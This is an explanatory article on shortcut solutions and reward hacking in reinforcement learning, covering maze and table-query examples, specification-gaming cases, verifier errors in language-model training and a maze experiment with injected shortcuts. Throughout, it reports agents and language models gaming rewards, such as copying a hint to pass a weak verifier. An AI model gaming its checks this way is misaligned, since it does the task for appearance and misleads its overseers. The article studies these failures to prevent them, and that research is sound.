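# Shortcut solutions in underspecified reward functions and how they affect the generalisation of reinforcement-learning agents

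## What it means for a reward to accept behaviour that ignores the instruction

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Reinforcement learning has produced agents that beat top professionals at Go and poker, and developers now use it to improve large language models at mathematics and coding.

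Reward functions are often underspecified, meaning they give full marks to some unintended behaviour as well as the intended behaviour. An agent trained on such a reward can score perfectly by using a shortcut and then fail in cases where the shortcut doesn't work.

This is easiest to study when the agent is given an instruction, because the instruction determines which behaviour is right. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) uses the following notation. The instruction x is a piece of text. The trajectory a is the agent's full response, such as a sequence of moves or a program. The side information y is a fact hidden from the agent, such as the coordinates of a goal or the correct answer to a question. The reward R(a | x, y) is 1 if the trajectory passes a check that uses y, and 0 otherwise. The agent is a policy π(a | x),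 which assigns a probability to every possible trajectory given the instruction.

The trajectories with R(a | x, y) = 1 make up the accepted set for x, written A⁺(x). A shortcut solution is a trajectory in this set that does not follow the instruction. Other names for it in the literature are "spurious trajectory", "false positive" and "hack".

The same notation fits much of the current training of language models. The prompt is x, the response is a, the reference answer or test suite is y, and a program called a verifier computes R. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. Verifiers can accept wrong answers, and they can also reject right ones, for instance "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the accepted set splits into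 correct responses and hacks. Training maximises the probability that a response is in the accepted set, averaged over prompts, so a model that gives 90 correct responses in 100 and no hacks scores the same as one that gives 10 correct responses and 80 hacks.

### A maze and a medal table

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small cases. In one, an agent that cannot see the maze receives the instruction "Right Up Up Right" and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal, which lies two squares to the right and two squares up. Three action sequences get there:

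- right, up, up, right
- left, right, right, up, up, right
- up, right, right, up

Only the top route follows the instruction. The middle one steps left and back again before walking the instructed route. The bottom one is the more instructive failure because it swaps every "Right" for an "Up" and vice versa. The instruction contains two of each, so the swapped route ends on the same square. An agent that had learned the two words the wrong way round would therefore earn full reward. Given "Right Right Up", the same agent would finish one square right and two up instead of two right and one up. Agarwal and Norouzi (2019), in a blog post that shares the paper's title, point out that a blind agent can handle new instructions only by interpreting the words correctly.

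In the other case, the agent is asked which nation won the most silver medals in a table of Olympic-style results. It has to write a short database query, and it earns a reward of 1 if the query returns the right answer, "USA". In the table, the United States has 12 silver medals, 10 gold medals and rank 1. A query for the nation with the most silver returns "USA", but so do queries for the nation with the most gold and the nation with the lowest rank number. China has 11 silver medals. If it had two more, the right query would return China, while the other two would still return the United States.

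The formula R(a | x, y) includes the instruction x, but neither check uses it. The maze check compares the agent's final square with the goal, and the table check compares the returned answer with "USA". The instruction is related to the reward only because its author chose one that leads to y, and many other trajectories also lead to y.

### Underspecified, wrong and sparse rewards

Agarwal and colleagues call their rewards both sparse and underspecified, and the maze shows how the two differ. A reward is sparse when few trajectories earn it. There are 256 possible sequences of four moves, and on an open grid six of them reach the goal (the six orderings of two rights and two ups). An agent that moves at random will mostly earn no reward and so have nothing to learn from. The reward is underspecified because five of those six sequences do not follow the instruction. More exploration helps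 with sparsity because the agent eventually reaches the goal, but it doesn't fix underspecification and can make the problem worse by exposing the agent to more shortcuts.

Sparse and underspecified rewards can both leave a training algorithm without a signal. Many language-model pipelines sample a group of responses to one prompt and compare each response's reward with the group's average. As Gupta and Joshi note, a group in which every response has the same reward gives no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. This usually happens with a sparse reward because every response fails, but it also happens when every response is accepted, even if half of them are shortcuts. Which accepted trajectory an agent settles on therefore depends on other features of training.

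An underspecified reward gives the intended behaviour the top score but gives other behaviours the same score, whereas a wrong reward scores some other behaviour higher. The standard example of a wrong reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never needed to finish the race, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. An agent that raced properly would have scored less, so better optimisation leads away from the intended behaviour.

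*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses the boat alongside a robot task that is closer to the maze. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the block raises that face, but so does flipping it over, which is what the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues describe such a specification as too broad. They propose narrowing the set of accepted behaviours by also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

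A small change can turn an underspecified reward into a wrong one. If the reward also shrinks with every second that passes, as it does in many reinforcement-learning set-ups, a quick flip receives more reward than a slow stack.

An agent's behaviour alone does not show whether the fault is in the reward or in the learning. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise on a small grid with pits, the agent receives a reward for falling into a pit. When that reward was 20, the best policy under the written reward was to walk into the nearest pit, and the learned policy did so in all ten runs. When it was 5, the agent still headed for a pit, but the best policy did not; the agent had not learned well enough. The exercise's designers at first misread this second case as reward hacking.

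"Reward hacking" is the broadest of these terms. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use it for cases where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that this condition is very hard to meet. Underspecified rewards easily fail it. Suppose one agent follows the instruction 80 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, while another takes a shortcut that the written reward accepts 90 percent of the time and never follows the instruction. If each success earns 100, replacing the first agent with the second raises the expected written reward from 80 to 90 and lowers the expected true reward from 80 to 0.

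### Training, validation and test cases

To find out whether an agent has learned the instruction or a shortcut, researchers test it on cases it wasn't trained on. They train the agent on a training set, use a validation set to make choices such as how large the learning steps should be or which of several runs to keep, and score the final agent on a test set. They keep the validation and test sets separate because the candidate with the best validation score owes part of that score to luck. For their maze experiment, Agarwal and colleagues generated 300 mazes, used 80% for training and 20% for validation, and tested on 300 more.

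"Unseen" can mean several things. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats everything that distinguishes one task instance from another as its context, and defines a test by which contexts are used for training and which for testing. For an agent that follows instructions, a test may involve new wording ("go east" where training always had "Right"), new instructions that reorder familiar words or are longer than any in training, or a new environment. For example, the test tables in WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables, have column names that never occur in training. *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues) tests unseen instructions and changed environment dynamics separately.

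What a test varies determines which shortcuts it can detect. Suppose a robot always grabs the most prominent object on the table. If the instruction usually names that object, the robot will do well even in new scenes. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed reveals the shortcut, because the robot still grabs the same object. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, includes a test of this kind.

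Kirk and colleagues also distinguish between test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases and test cases drawn from a different one. In Procgen, a suite of video games with machine-generated levels, agents train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. A robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real room faces a different distribution.

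That distinction is central to the term "shortcut learning", which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a common name for failures that different fields had described separately. Comparative psychologists, for example, call it unintended cue learning; one group of rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed.

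In the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut passes tests drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and a rule that fails even those tests counts as overfitting. Shortcut solutions in the maze sense do not fit neatly, since adding them to the training data lowered success even on new mazes from the same generator. The pictures also leave two rules equally good in the stars-and-moons example, whereas the reward does so in the maze. Geirhos and colleagues still connect the two cases, listing loopholes in reward functions as shortcuts and citing a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing.

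### Three gaps

Studies of underspecified rewards measure the damage in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Suppose two agents share the same design and training instructions. One trains on an underspecified reward, and the other trains on a strict check, which tests the same behaviour but rejects the shortcuts. The percentages below are invented.

| Agent | Training cases, underspecified reward | Unseen cases, underspecified reward | Unseen cases, strict check |
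|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the underspecified reward | 98 | 80 | 60 |
| Trained on the strict check | 97 | 88 | 85 |

The train-test gap is one agent's success on training cases minus its success on unseen cases. For the agent in the top row, it is 98 − 80 = 18 points. The reward gap is the difference between the two agents' success on the same unseen cases. It is 85 − 60 = 25 points under the strict check but only 8 under the underspecified reward, so readers need to know which check was used. The acceptance gap is the underspecified score minus the strict score for the same set of outputs, here 80 − 60 = 20 points.

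None of these numbers determines the others. If every accepted output had followed the instruction, with the 98 and the 80 unchanged, the strict score would rise to 80 and the acceptance gap would vanish, but the train-test gap would still be 18. An agent with a shortcut that works on every case, seen or unseen, has a train-test gap of zero but may have an enormous acceptance gap. Kirk and colleagues note that an agent acting at random also has a train-test gap of zero, and they recommend reading the gap alongside test performance.

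Some of the gaps are also harder to measure than others. Measuring a train-test gap requires only some held-back cases. An acceptance gap requires a strict check, which the training record cannot replace, because Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, responses and rewards logged in training look the same whether or not any accepted response is wrong. A reward gap requires a second training run, which outsiders can rarely carry out for a commercial system. The maze experiment of Agarwal and colleagues reports only how often each agent reached the goal, so its results can be used to calculate a train-test gap and a reward gap but not an acceptance gap.

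*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes the strict verifier as an operational proxy for correctness. An acceptance gap of zero therefore means only that the strict verifier rejected nothing further, and some of the accepted behaviour may still be incorrect.

Papers use different names for the acceptance gap. Ray calls it the "reward-correctness gap", and Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call it the "hacking gap". Confusingly, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward gap" for the written reward minus the true one, which is also the acceptance gap and involves no second agent. The acceptance gap and the reward gap can differ greatly in practice. When Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code-writing models on a weak and a stronger set of tests, the weak tests inflated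 the training reward by 8.37 points, while the reward gap on unseen tasks was 0.20.

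## Why equal reward leaves the choice of solution to the training process

Once all of an agent's trajectories fall inside the accepted set, its expected reward is 1, the maximum. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state as a theorem that any policy that puts all its probability on accepted responses is optimal, whether it always gives the same response or spreads its probability over thousands. The training process, starting with the exact formula it maximises, determines whether the agent learns the intended trajectory or a shortcut.

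### Three training objectives

Agarwal and colleagues compare three such formulas. Let p be the total probability that the agent gives to accepted trajectories for one instruction. Each objective adds up one of the following quantities over all training instructions:

- Expected return with an entropy bonus: p + τH. The entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and the designer chooses the small number τ. This is the usual objective in reinforcement learning.
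- Maximum marginal likelihood: log p.
- Iterative maximum likelihood: the average of log π(a | x) over every trajectory a in the accepted set. Nobody knows the full set in advance, so the algorithm trains on the accepted trajectories it has found so far, samples more, and repeats.

Suppose the accepted set holds just two trajectories. One agent produces them 99 and 1 percent of the time, and another produces each half the time. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

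| Objective | Split 99 to 1 | Split 50 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, τ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected return, τ = 0.1 | 1.006 | 1.069 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 0 | 0 |
| Iterative maximum likelihood | −2.31 | −0.69 |

Plain expected return and marginal likelihood do not distinguish the two agents. The two objectives differ only in how they weight one instruction against another. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) shows that the gradient of expected return weights each accepted trajectory by its current probability, so an instruction whose accepted trajectories have a total probability p of 0.001 gets a total weight of only 0.001. Marginal likelihood divides these weights by p, which brings every instruction's total to 1 but leaves the proportions among its trajectories unchanged.

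Iterative maximum likelihood scores the even split much higher. Agarwal and colleagues explain the contrast with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, so swapping P and Q changes the result. Iterative maximum likelihood minimises KL(π*‖π), where the target distribution π* gives every accepted trajectory the same probability. Maximising expected return with an entropy bonus is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*), where π* is now proportional to exp(R/τ) and so gives rejected trajectories a little probability too.

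If the agent drops one of the two accepted trajectories entirely, KL(π*‖π) is infinite, because it averages over trajectories from π*, including the one the agent never produces. KL(π‖π*) is only about log 2, or 0.69, and the objective multiplies it by τ, so at τ = 0.1 the loss is 0.07. This is why researchers call the two directions "mode covering" and "mode seeking" respectively. An agent flexible enough to match π* exactly would reach it by minimising either divergence. The choice of direction matters when the agent can't match π*, or when τ is close to zero.

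Spreading probability evenly over the accepted solutions helps with finding them, but it doesn't make the agent likely to follow the instruction. In the open maze, an even spread over the six shortest routes gives the intended one a probability of only 1/6. Guu and colleagues studied a task in which a model turns a description into a program that rearranges objects. They found on average at least 1,600 programs per example that produced the right result, almost all of them spurious. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use iterative maximum likelihood to collect trajectories and expected return to train the final agent.

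### How a head start grows

When τ = 0, we can work out exactly what happens to two accepted trajectories. Suppose there is one instruction and a finite list of trajectories, each with its own adjustable number z, called a logit. A trajectory's weight is e^z, and its probability is its weight divided by Z, the sum of all the weights. Training follows the gradient of p in very small steps. The shortcut has weight A, and the intended trajectory has weight B.

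1. The gradient raises the logit of an accepted trajectory at a rate equal to its probability times (1 − p). That is (A/Z)(1 − p) for the shortcut and (B/Z)(1 − p) for the intended trajectory, so the more probable one rises faster.
2. When a logit rises, the reciprocal of its weight falls at the same rate times that reciprocal. So 1/A changes at the rate −(1/A)(A/Z)(1 − p), which simplifies to −(1 − p)/Z.
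3. A has cancelled out, and the same steps give the same rate for 1/B. The difference 1/A − 1/B therefore stays constant throughout training.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for mixtures of fixed policies, of which this is a simple case.

If the shortcut's weight A starts at 0.06 and the intended trajectory's weight B starts at 0.02, with weights that sum to 1 at the start, then 1/A is 16.7 and 1/B is 50. The difference between them stays at 33.3 during training. When A has grown tenfold to 0.6, 1/A is 1.67, so 1/B is 35 and B is about 0.029. The ratio of A to B has gone from 3 to 1 to 21 to 1, and the shortcut's share of accepted trajectories has risen from 75 to about 95 percent. Because 1/B always stays above 33.3, the intended trajectory's weight never passes 0.03.

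Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how far this process goes in their general setting, but in the example the shortcut's weight grows without limit. The changes to the logits always sum to zero, so if the weight levelled off, the rejected trajectories would keep some of the probability, p would stay below 1, and the gradient would go on raising it. As the weight grows, the probability of the intended trajectory eventually shrinks towards zero, even though the shortcut and the intended trajectory both earn a reward of 1 every time.

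The result depends on having one instruction, a separate logit for each trajectory, exact gradients, tiny steps and no entropy bonus. Marginal likelihood follows the same path at a different speed, since for a single instruction its gradient points in the same direction. Iterative maximum likelihood pushes the rarer trajectory harder and ends in an even split. Barzdukas and colleagues also consider the natural gradient, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change and would keep the ratio at 3 to 1.

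Practical training estimates the gradient from samples, which is another reason it can favour a shortcut over the intended trajectory. Lochab and colleagues analyse this effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-comparison method mentioned earlier. In a group of eight samples, a shortcut with probability 0.06 appears at least once 39 percent of the time, while an intended response with probability 0.02 appears only 15 percent of the time. Training doesn't directly reinforce a response that isn't sampled. In a small simulation, three correct outputs started with equal probability, but chance put one ahead and training amplified its lead until it had nearly all the probability.

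Shortcuts often start out more probable than correct solutions because they are shorter. Guu and colleagues point out that a model that initially chooses almost uniformly at each step gives a long program far less probability than a short one. In their illustration, the spurious program starts out about 100 times as likely as the correct one, so it receives roughly 99 percent of the gradient.

### What an entropy bonus changes

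With an entropy bonus (τ > 0), the same derivation shows that 1/B − 1/A is no longer constant but changes at the rate −(τ/Z) log(A/B). This rate is negative whenever the shortcut is more probable, so the gap closes. At the optimum, all accepted trajectories have equal probability, and each rejected trajectory has e^(−1/τ) times that probability.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable with or without entropy regularisation. Their equation agrees with the derivation above, but it describes only expected return, and an entropy bonus changes the objective. Their remedy also changes the learning signal, by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have.

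Their claims about practice are better supported. On a grid with several equally good goals, GRPO still put most of its probability on one goal despite an entropy bonus. One difficulty is the number of wrong answers. At τ = 0.1, a rejected trajectory has 0.000045 times the weight of an accepted one, but a million rejected trajectories have 45 times the weight of a single accepted one. A smaller τ avoids this but also weakens the pull towards an even spread. Lochab and colleagues found that an entropy bonus over all outputs gave small, inconsistent gains on mathematics problems and was sensitive to the size of τ. Their measure of diversity among correct solutions was 0.154 with the bonus, compared with 0.182 for ordinary GRPO.

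Even a bonus that worked perfectly would treat the intended trajectory and each shortcut alike.

### Two routes to failure

So far this section has considered only one instruction, but generalisation concerns what the agent does when given others. How a shortcut harms generalisation depends on what the agent can observe.

An agent that sees only the text can fail by memorising. Suppose the blind maze agent answers "Right Up Up Right" with up, right, right, up, and "Right Right Up" with right, up, right. Both responses reach their goals, but no fixed meaning of the two words produces both. The first requires "Right" to mean up, and the second requires it to mean right in one place and up in another. An agent with enough parameters can still earn full reward by storing a separate response for each training instruction, but it then has no consistent rule to apply to a new instruction. Agarwal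 and colleagues give a related warning that the preference a policy learns among successful trajectories may be "overly complex".

An agent that also sees the scene can take the simpler route of ignoring the text and inferring the goal from the scene. This earns full reward if some rule g gives the right goal g(s) for every training scene s. For instance, if a flag always marks the goal, "go to the flag" is such a rule. When the goal is only partly predictable from the scene, the best agent that ignores the text goes to the most likely goal in each scene. If instructions name the most prominent object 90 percent of the time, that agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, and reading the text would increase its reward only in the other 10 percent of cases.

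Moya and colleagues built a language-model task that meets this condition. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. They fine-tuned a small model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses, but only 2.2 percent of all responses were correct, an acceptance gap of 97.2 percentage points.

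The memorising agent fails when given new instructions, whereas the agent that reads the goal from the scene fails only when the cue is missing or conflicts with the text.

### When shared structure favours the intended solution

There is a good argument that training on many instructions should prevent much of this. In an example from Guu and colleagues, several instructions mention a "yellow hat". The correct programs all translate the phrase the same way, while the spurious programs follow no consistent pattern. If the model uses the same parameters for every example, the updates from correct programs add up and those from spurious programs may cancel out.

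Extending the earlier derivation to N instructions shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each instruction has its own shortcut, with a starting weight of 0.06, and an intended trajectory, with a starting weight of 0.02, and one shared logit controls all N intended trajectories. All N instructions then raise that logit at once, and the constant quantity becomes N/A − 1/B, where A is a shortcut's weight and B is an intended trajectory's. With N = 3, the shortcut's weight stays at three times the intended trajectory's. With any larger N, the intended trajectory overtakes the shortcut. With N = 30, the intended trajectory's weight grows without limit, while each shortcut's weight never passes 0.067.

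The argument fails if the shortcut is just as consistent. When one shared logit also controls all N shortcuts, both solutions receive N pushes and the shortcut keeps its lead. "Go to the flag" and "copy the hint" are shortcuts of this kind.

Guu and colleagues found a shortcut in one part of their task, where descriptions identified people by their shirts and hats but a program could also pick them out by position. For one training example, a model trained with marginal likelihood and a standard search gave 89 percent of its probability to a program that used position numbers. At test time, the model referred to people only by position. Giving equal weight to all the accepted programs that the search found raised accuracy in this part of the task from 33.5 to 42.4 percent. In another part, where position was the only way to refer to objects, the same change lowered accuracy from 34.3 to 23.5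 percent, so spreading probability more evenly does not always help.

Shared structure also cannot help if the agent never finds the intended trajectories, or if too few training instructions share a word. It can also spread a mistake from some prompts to others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses language models that train without reference answers and instead treat the most common answer in each group as correct. If one answer is the most common in more groups than any other, the update raises a bias term that all prompts share, which makes that answer more likely on every prompt.

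### Random and systematic verifier errors

The analysis so far concerns a check that always accepts the same shortcuts. Verifiers for language models also make errors that look more like noise, and these have a different effect.

GRPO does not distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose a group of eight responses contains three correct answers, three wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and two that it rejects. The average reward is 0.75, so all six accepted responses receive the same advantage of +0.25 before scaling, and the two rejected ones receive −0.75. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* proves that a model can get stuck this way, because once it gives the same rewarded answer to every prompt, its updates are zero.

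Random errors are fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's errors random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. If the verifier accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong responses and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong responses is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A verifier that accepts 10 percent of wrong responses and rejects 20 percent of right ones gives wrong responses an average reward of 0.1 and right responses 0.8. If half the responses are right, the overall average is 0.45, and subtracting it leaves right responses with +0.35 on average and wrong ones with −0.35. A perfect verifier would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the errors shrink the signal to 70 percent, but it still favours right responses. The signal disappears when the two error rates add up to 1 and reverses when they add up to more than 1. This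 scaling is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group average. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor.

A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword or a format. Suppose 50 percent of responses are right, 45 percent are wrong and rejected, and 5 percent are wrong but contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept them every time. The verifier again accepts 10 percent of wrong responses. But a response with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, so more samples only confirm that the phrase is rewarded. If the verifier also rejects 20 percent of right responses at random, a right response gets an average reward of 0.8, while one with the phrase still gets 1. The reward is then wrong as well as underspecified, because using the phrase maximises expected reward.

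A measured error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of what training will do. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs at first. Their conclusion rests partly on experiments with injected verifier errors.

### When accepted errors take over

Gupta and Joshi also note that there is still no theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training like the one for random errors. Moya and colleagues provide part of such a theory, using the exact gradient of expected reward instead of GRPO. They keep the verifier and prompts fixed and, as before, assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. If q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q).

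As training raises the acceptance rate p, correctness gains from the extra accepted responses and loses from any rise in q, the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain, that is, when pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ, where a dot means a rate of change. So hacks can make up a growing share of accepted responses while the model is still becoming more accurate overall.

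To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues compute a direction for each of three groups: correct responses (G), hacks (H) and rejected responses (N). The direction s for a group is the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The left-hand term, leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The other term, hack bias, is never negative, and it is larger when hacks already make up more of the accepted responses.

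With one instruction and a separate logit for each group, the leakage is −1 and the bias is 2q, so the hacked share q grows only if it is already above one half. This matches the earlier example, where the shortcut began with 75 percent of the accepted probability. Sharing parameters changes the threshold. If 30 instructions share one logit for their correct responses and each has its own hack, q must exceed 30/31, or about 97 percent, to grow. If they instead share one logit for the hack and each needs its own correct response, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3 percent, so a hack that works across many instructions can spread from a very small initial share.

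Moya and colleagues tested the theory in a simple simulated problem with three starting values of q. From 0.1, both reward and correctness improved. From 0.3, correctness improved and then declined while the reward kept rising. From 0.5, correctness declined throughout. The condition applies only to the model's current parameters, so a hacked share that is shrinking now may grow later. Practical training also differs from the theory because it uses sampled gradients, finite steps and more complicated optimisers.

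They also prove that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct responses. Swapping the labels "hack" and "correct" would leave the record unchanged, so an update that reduced hacks under one labelling would reduce correct responses under the other. This limit applies to an entropy bonus and to any other penalty computed only from the policy and the verifier's rewards.

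The limit does not apply to methods with extra information about which responses are correct. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked accepted responses against the true answer and used the results to push the model away from hacks. The model answered 97.2 percent of test prompts correctly when they checked every accepted response, and 95.2 percent when they checked a quarter of them.

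## A maze experiment that adds shortcut solutions to the training data

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much shortcuts can harm generalisation by training the same kind of agent on the same mazes, with and without shortcuts in the training data. The agent reached the goal in 92.6 percent of unseen mazes when trained without shortcuts, and in 69.8 percent when trained with them.

### The mazes and the training data

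Each maze is a 7 by 7 grid with 14 deadly traps in random squares and a goal in one of the four corners. The agent is blind, as in the earlier example, and its instruction describes an optimal safe path. It must reach the goal within a step limit to earn its reward.

To make the task harder, Agarwal and colleagues reversed the instructions, so "Left Up Right" stands for the moves right, up, left. The agent's first move therefore depends on the last word. An agent that missed the reversal would make the right moves in the opposite order, and on an open grid it would still reach the goal. But traps cover more than a quarter of the squares, so that route will often be fatal.

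The training set has 240 mazes, the validation set has 60, and the test set has 300 more from the same random generator. The agent learns only from a fixed replay buffer, a store of successful trajectories that the researchers filled in advance. The learning algorithm, memory augmented policy optimisation (MAPO), maximises expected return and uses the stored successes to estimate it.

Agarwal and colleagues compared three set-ups:

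- **Correct trajectories only.** The buffer holds one trajectory for each maze, the one that the instruction describes. The paper calls this the oracle reward.
- **Shortcuts added.** The buffer also holds a fixed number of trajectories per maze that reach the goal without following the instruction. With at most 10 trajectories per instruction, there could be up to nine shortcuts for each correct route.
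- **Shortcuts added, with an auxiliary reward.** The buffer is the same as in the second set-up, but a learned extra reward ranks the successful trajectories, with its settings chosen to improve results on the validation mazes. The researchers tried two ways of learning it, called MeRL and BoRL.

For an agent that learns only from the buffer, the buffer acts as the accepted set, so adding shortcuts to it has much the same effect as replacing a strict check with an underspecified reward.

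### Ruling out other explanations

Agents fail on new mazes for many reasons that have nothing to do with shortcuts. The design deals with the main ones as follows.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent never found the correct trajectory | Both buffers contain it for every training maze |
| The network is too small or unsuited to the task | The same network reaches 92.6 percent on test mazes when the buffer has no shortcuts |
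| The agent did not learn the training set | Every agent succeeds on about 100 percent of training mazes |
| The test mazes are of a different kind | The same generator produces both sets, and every agent takes the same test |
| There are too few training mazes | Both agents train on the same 240 |

The first control is the hardest to achieve in ordinary training. A reward that accepts more trajectories makes success easier to find, so replacing a strict reward with a looser one changes both how the agent explores and which solution it chooses. An agent with the looser reward might do better overall because it had more successes to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues removed that advantage by supplying the correct trajectories from the start.

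In a workshop version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues add that the agents had the same training objective, expected return with an entropy bonus, so the objective cannot explain the difference either.

Because the agent is blind, it also cannot ignore the text and work out a route from the scene. Guessing would rarely work. If the traps are placed at random, a route that crosses five squares before the goal avoids all 14 traps only about 15 percent of the time, and it must also lead to the right corner.

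### Four times as many failures

The table gives the percentage of mazes in which each agent reached the goal, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Set-up | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trajectories only | about 100 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 92.6 ± 1.0 |
| Shortcuts added | about 100 | 73.0 ± 3.4 | 69.8 ± 2.5 |
| Shortcuts added, BoRL auxiliary reward | about 100 | 75.3 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 2.2 |
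| Shortcuts added, MeRL auxiliary reward | about 100 | 83.0 ± 3.6 | 74.5 ± 2.5 |

The reward falls from 92.6 to 69.8 percent, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. The failure rate rises from 7.4 to 30.2 percent, or from about 22 of the 300 test mazes to about 91. The gap is nine times the larger of the two standard deviations, so luck in training is not a plausible explanation.

Every agent succeeds on nearly all the training mazes, so its failure rate on new mazes is roughly its train-test gap. Even with a clean buffer, the agent's success rate is 7.4 points lower on new mazes. Adding shortcuts lowers it by another 22.8 points, a drop that can't be predicted from the training scores.

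The agent trained with shortcuts still does far better than guessing, so it must have learned a good deal about what the words mean. This fits the earlier argument that shared structure favours the intended solution, because each word has the same meaning in the correct trajectories for every maze.

The results do not show what the agent did when it failed. It may have repeated a memorised shortcut or mixed up the order of the moves. Some of its successes may also have been lucky, so it may have followed the instruction in fewer than 69.8 percent of the test mazes.

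### How much the auxiliary rewards recover

MeRL raises test success by 4.7 points, or 21 percent of the reward gap. On the validation mazes it recovers 10.0 of 22.7 points, or 44 percent, but MeRL used those mazes to adjust the auxiliary reward, so the test figure is fairer. The MeRL agent scores 8.5 points lower on the test mazes than on the validation mazes, compared with about 3 points lower for the other three agents, so much of its apparent gain was specific to the 60 validation mazes.

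MeRL leaves 18.1 points of the 22.8-point gap between the underspecified and oracle rewards, and its agent still fails more than three times as often as the agent trained without shortcuts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that MeRL allows them to "bridge the gap". The result gives some support to their more modest conclusion that success on held-out cases can guide the learning of a reward.

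BoRL recovers 2.5 points, or 11 percent of the gap. With five runs per agent, the standard error of each improvement is roughly 1.5 points, so MeRL's gain is probably real but BoRL's could be due to chance.

The comparison is also uneven. The MeRL agent started from the agent already trained with shortcuts and then trained for another 5,000 passes through the data, while the other agents trained for 8,000 in total. The researchers did not test whether extra training alone would have helped. For BoRL, they ran 2,064 trials, about 20 times as many as they used to tune the other set-ups.

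The gains may be modest partly because the auxiliary reward compares counts of words and moves. For example, it checks whether the number of times "Left" appears in the instruction equals the number of left moves in the trajectory, and it makes similar comparisons for pairs of words and pairs of moves. Two routes that use the same moves in a different order have the same single-move counts, so only the pair counts can distinguish them.

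### Shortcuts that the agent did not find for itself

The biggest difference from ordinary training is that the researchers chose the shortcuts and put them in the buffer, instead of letting two agents explore under two different rewards.

When an agent gathers its own training data, its habits can make shortcut learning worse by creating misleading patterns in that data. In one experiment in *Bad Habits* (2023), an agent in a small maze learned from a buffer of its recent experience. When the buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, it mostly reflected the agent's latest habits, and misleading patterns dominated. More exploration could offset this, though in another of the paper's environments random exploration was not always enough.

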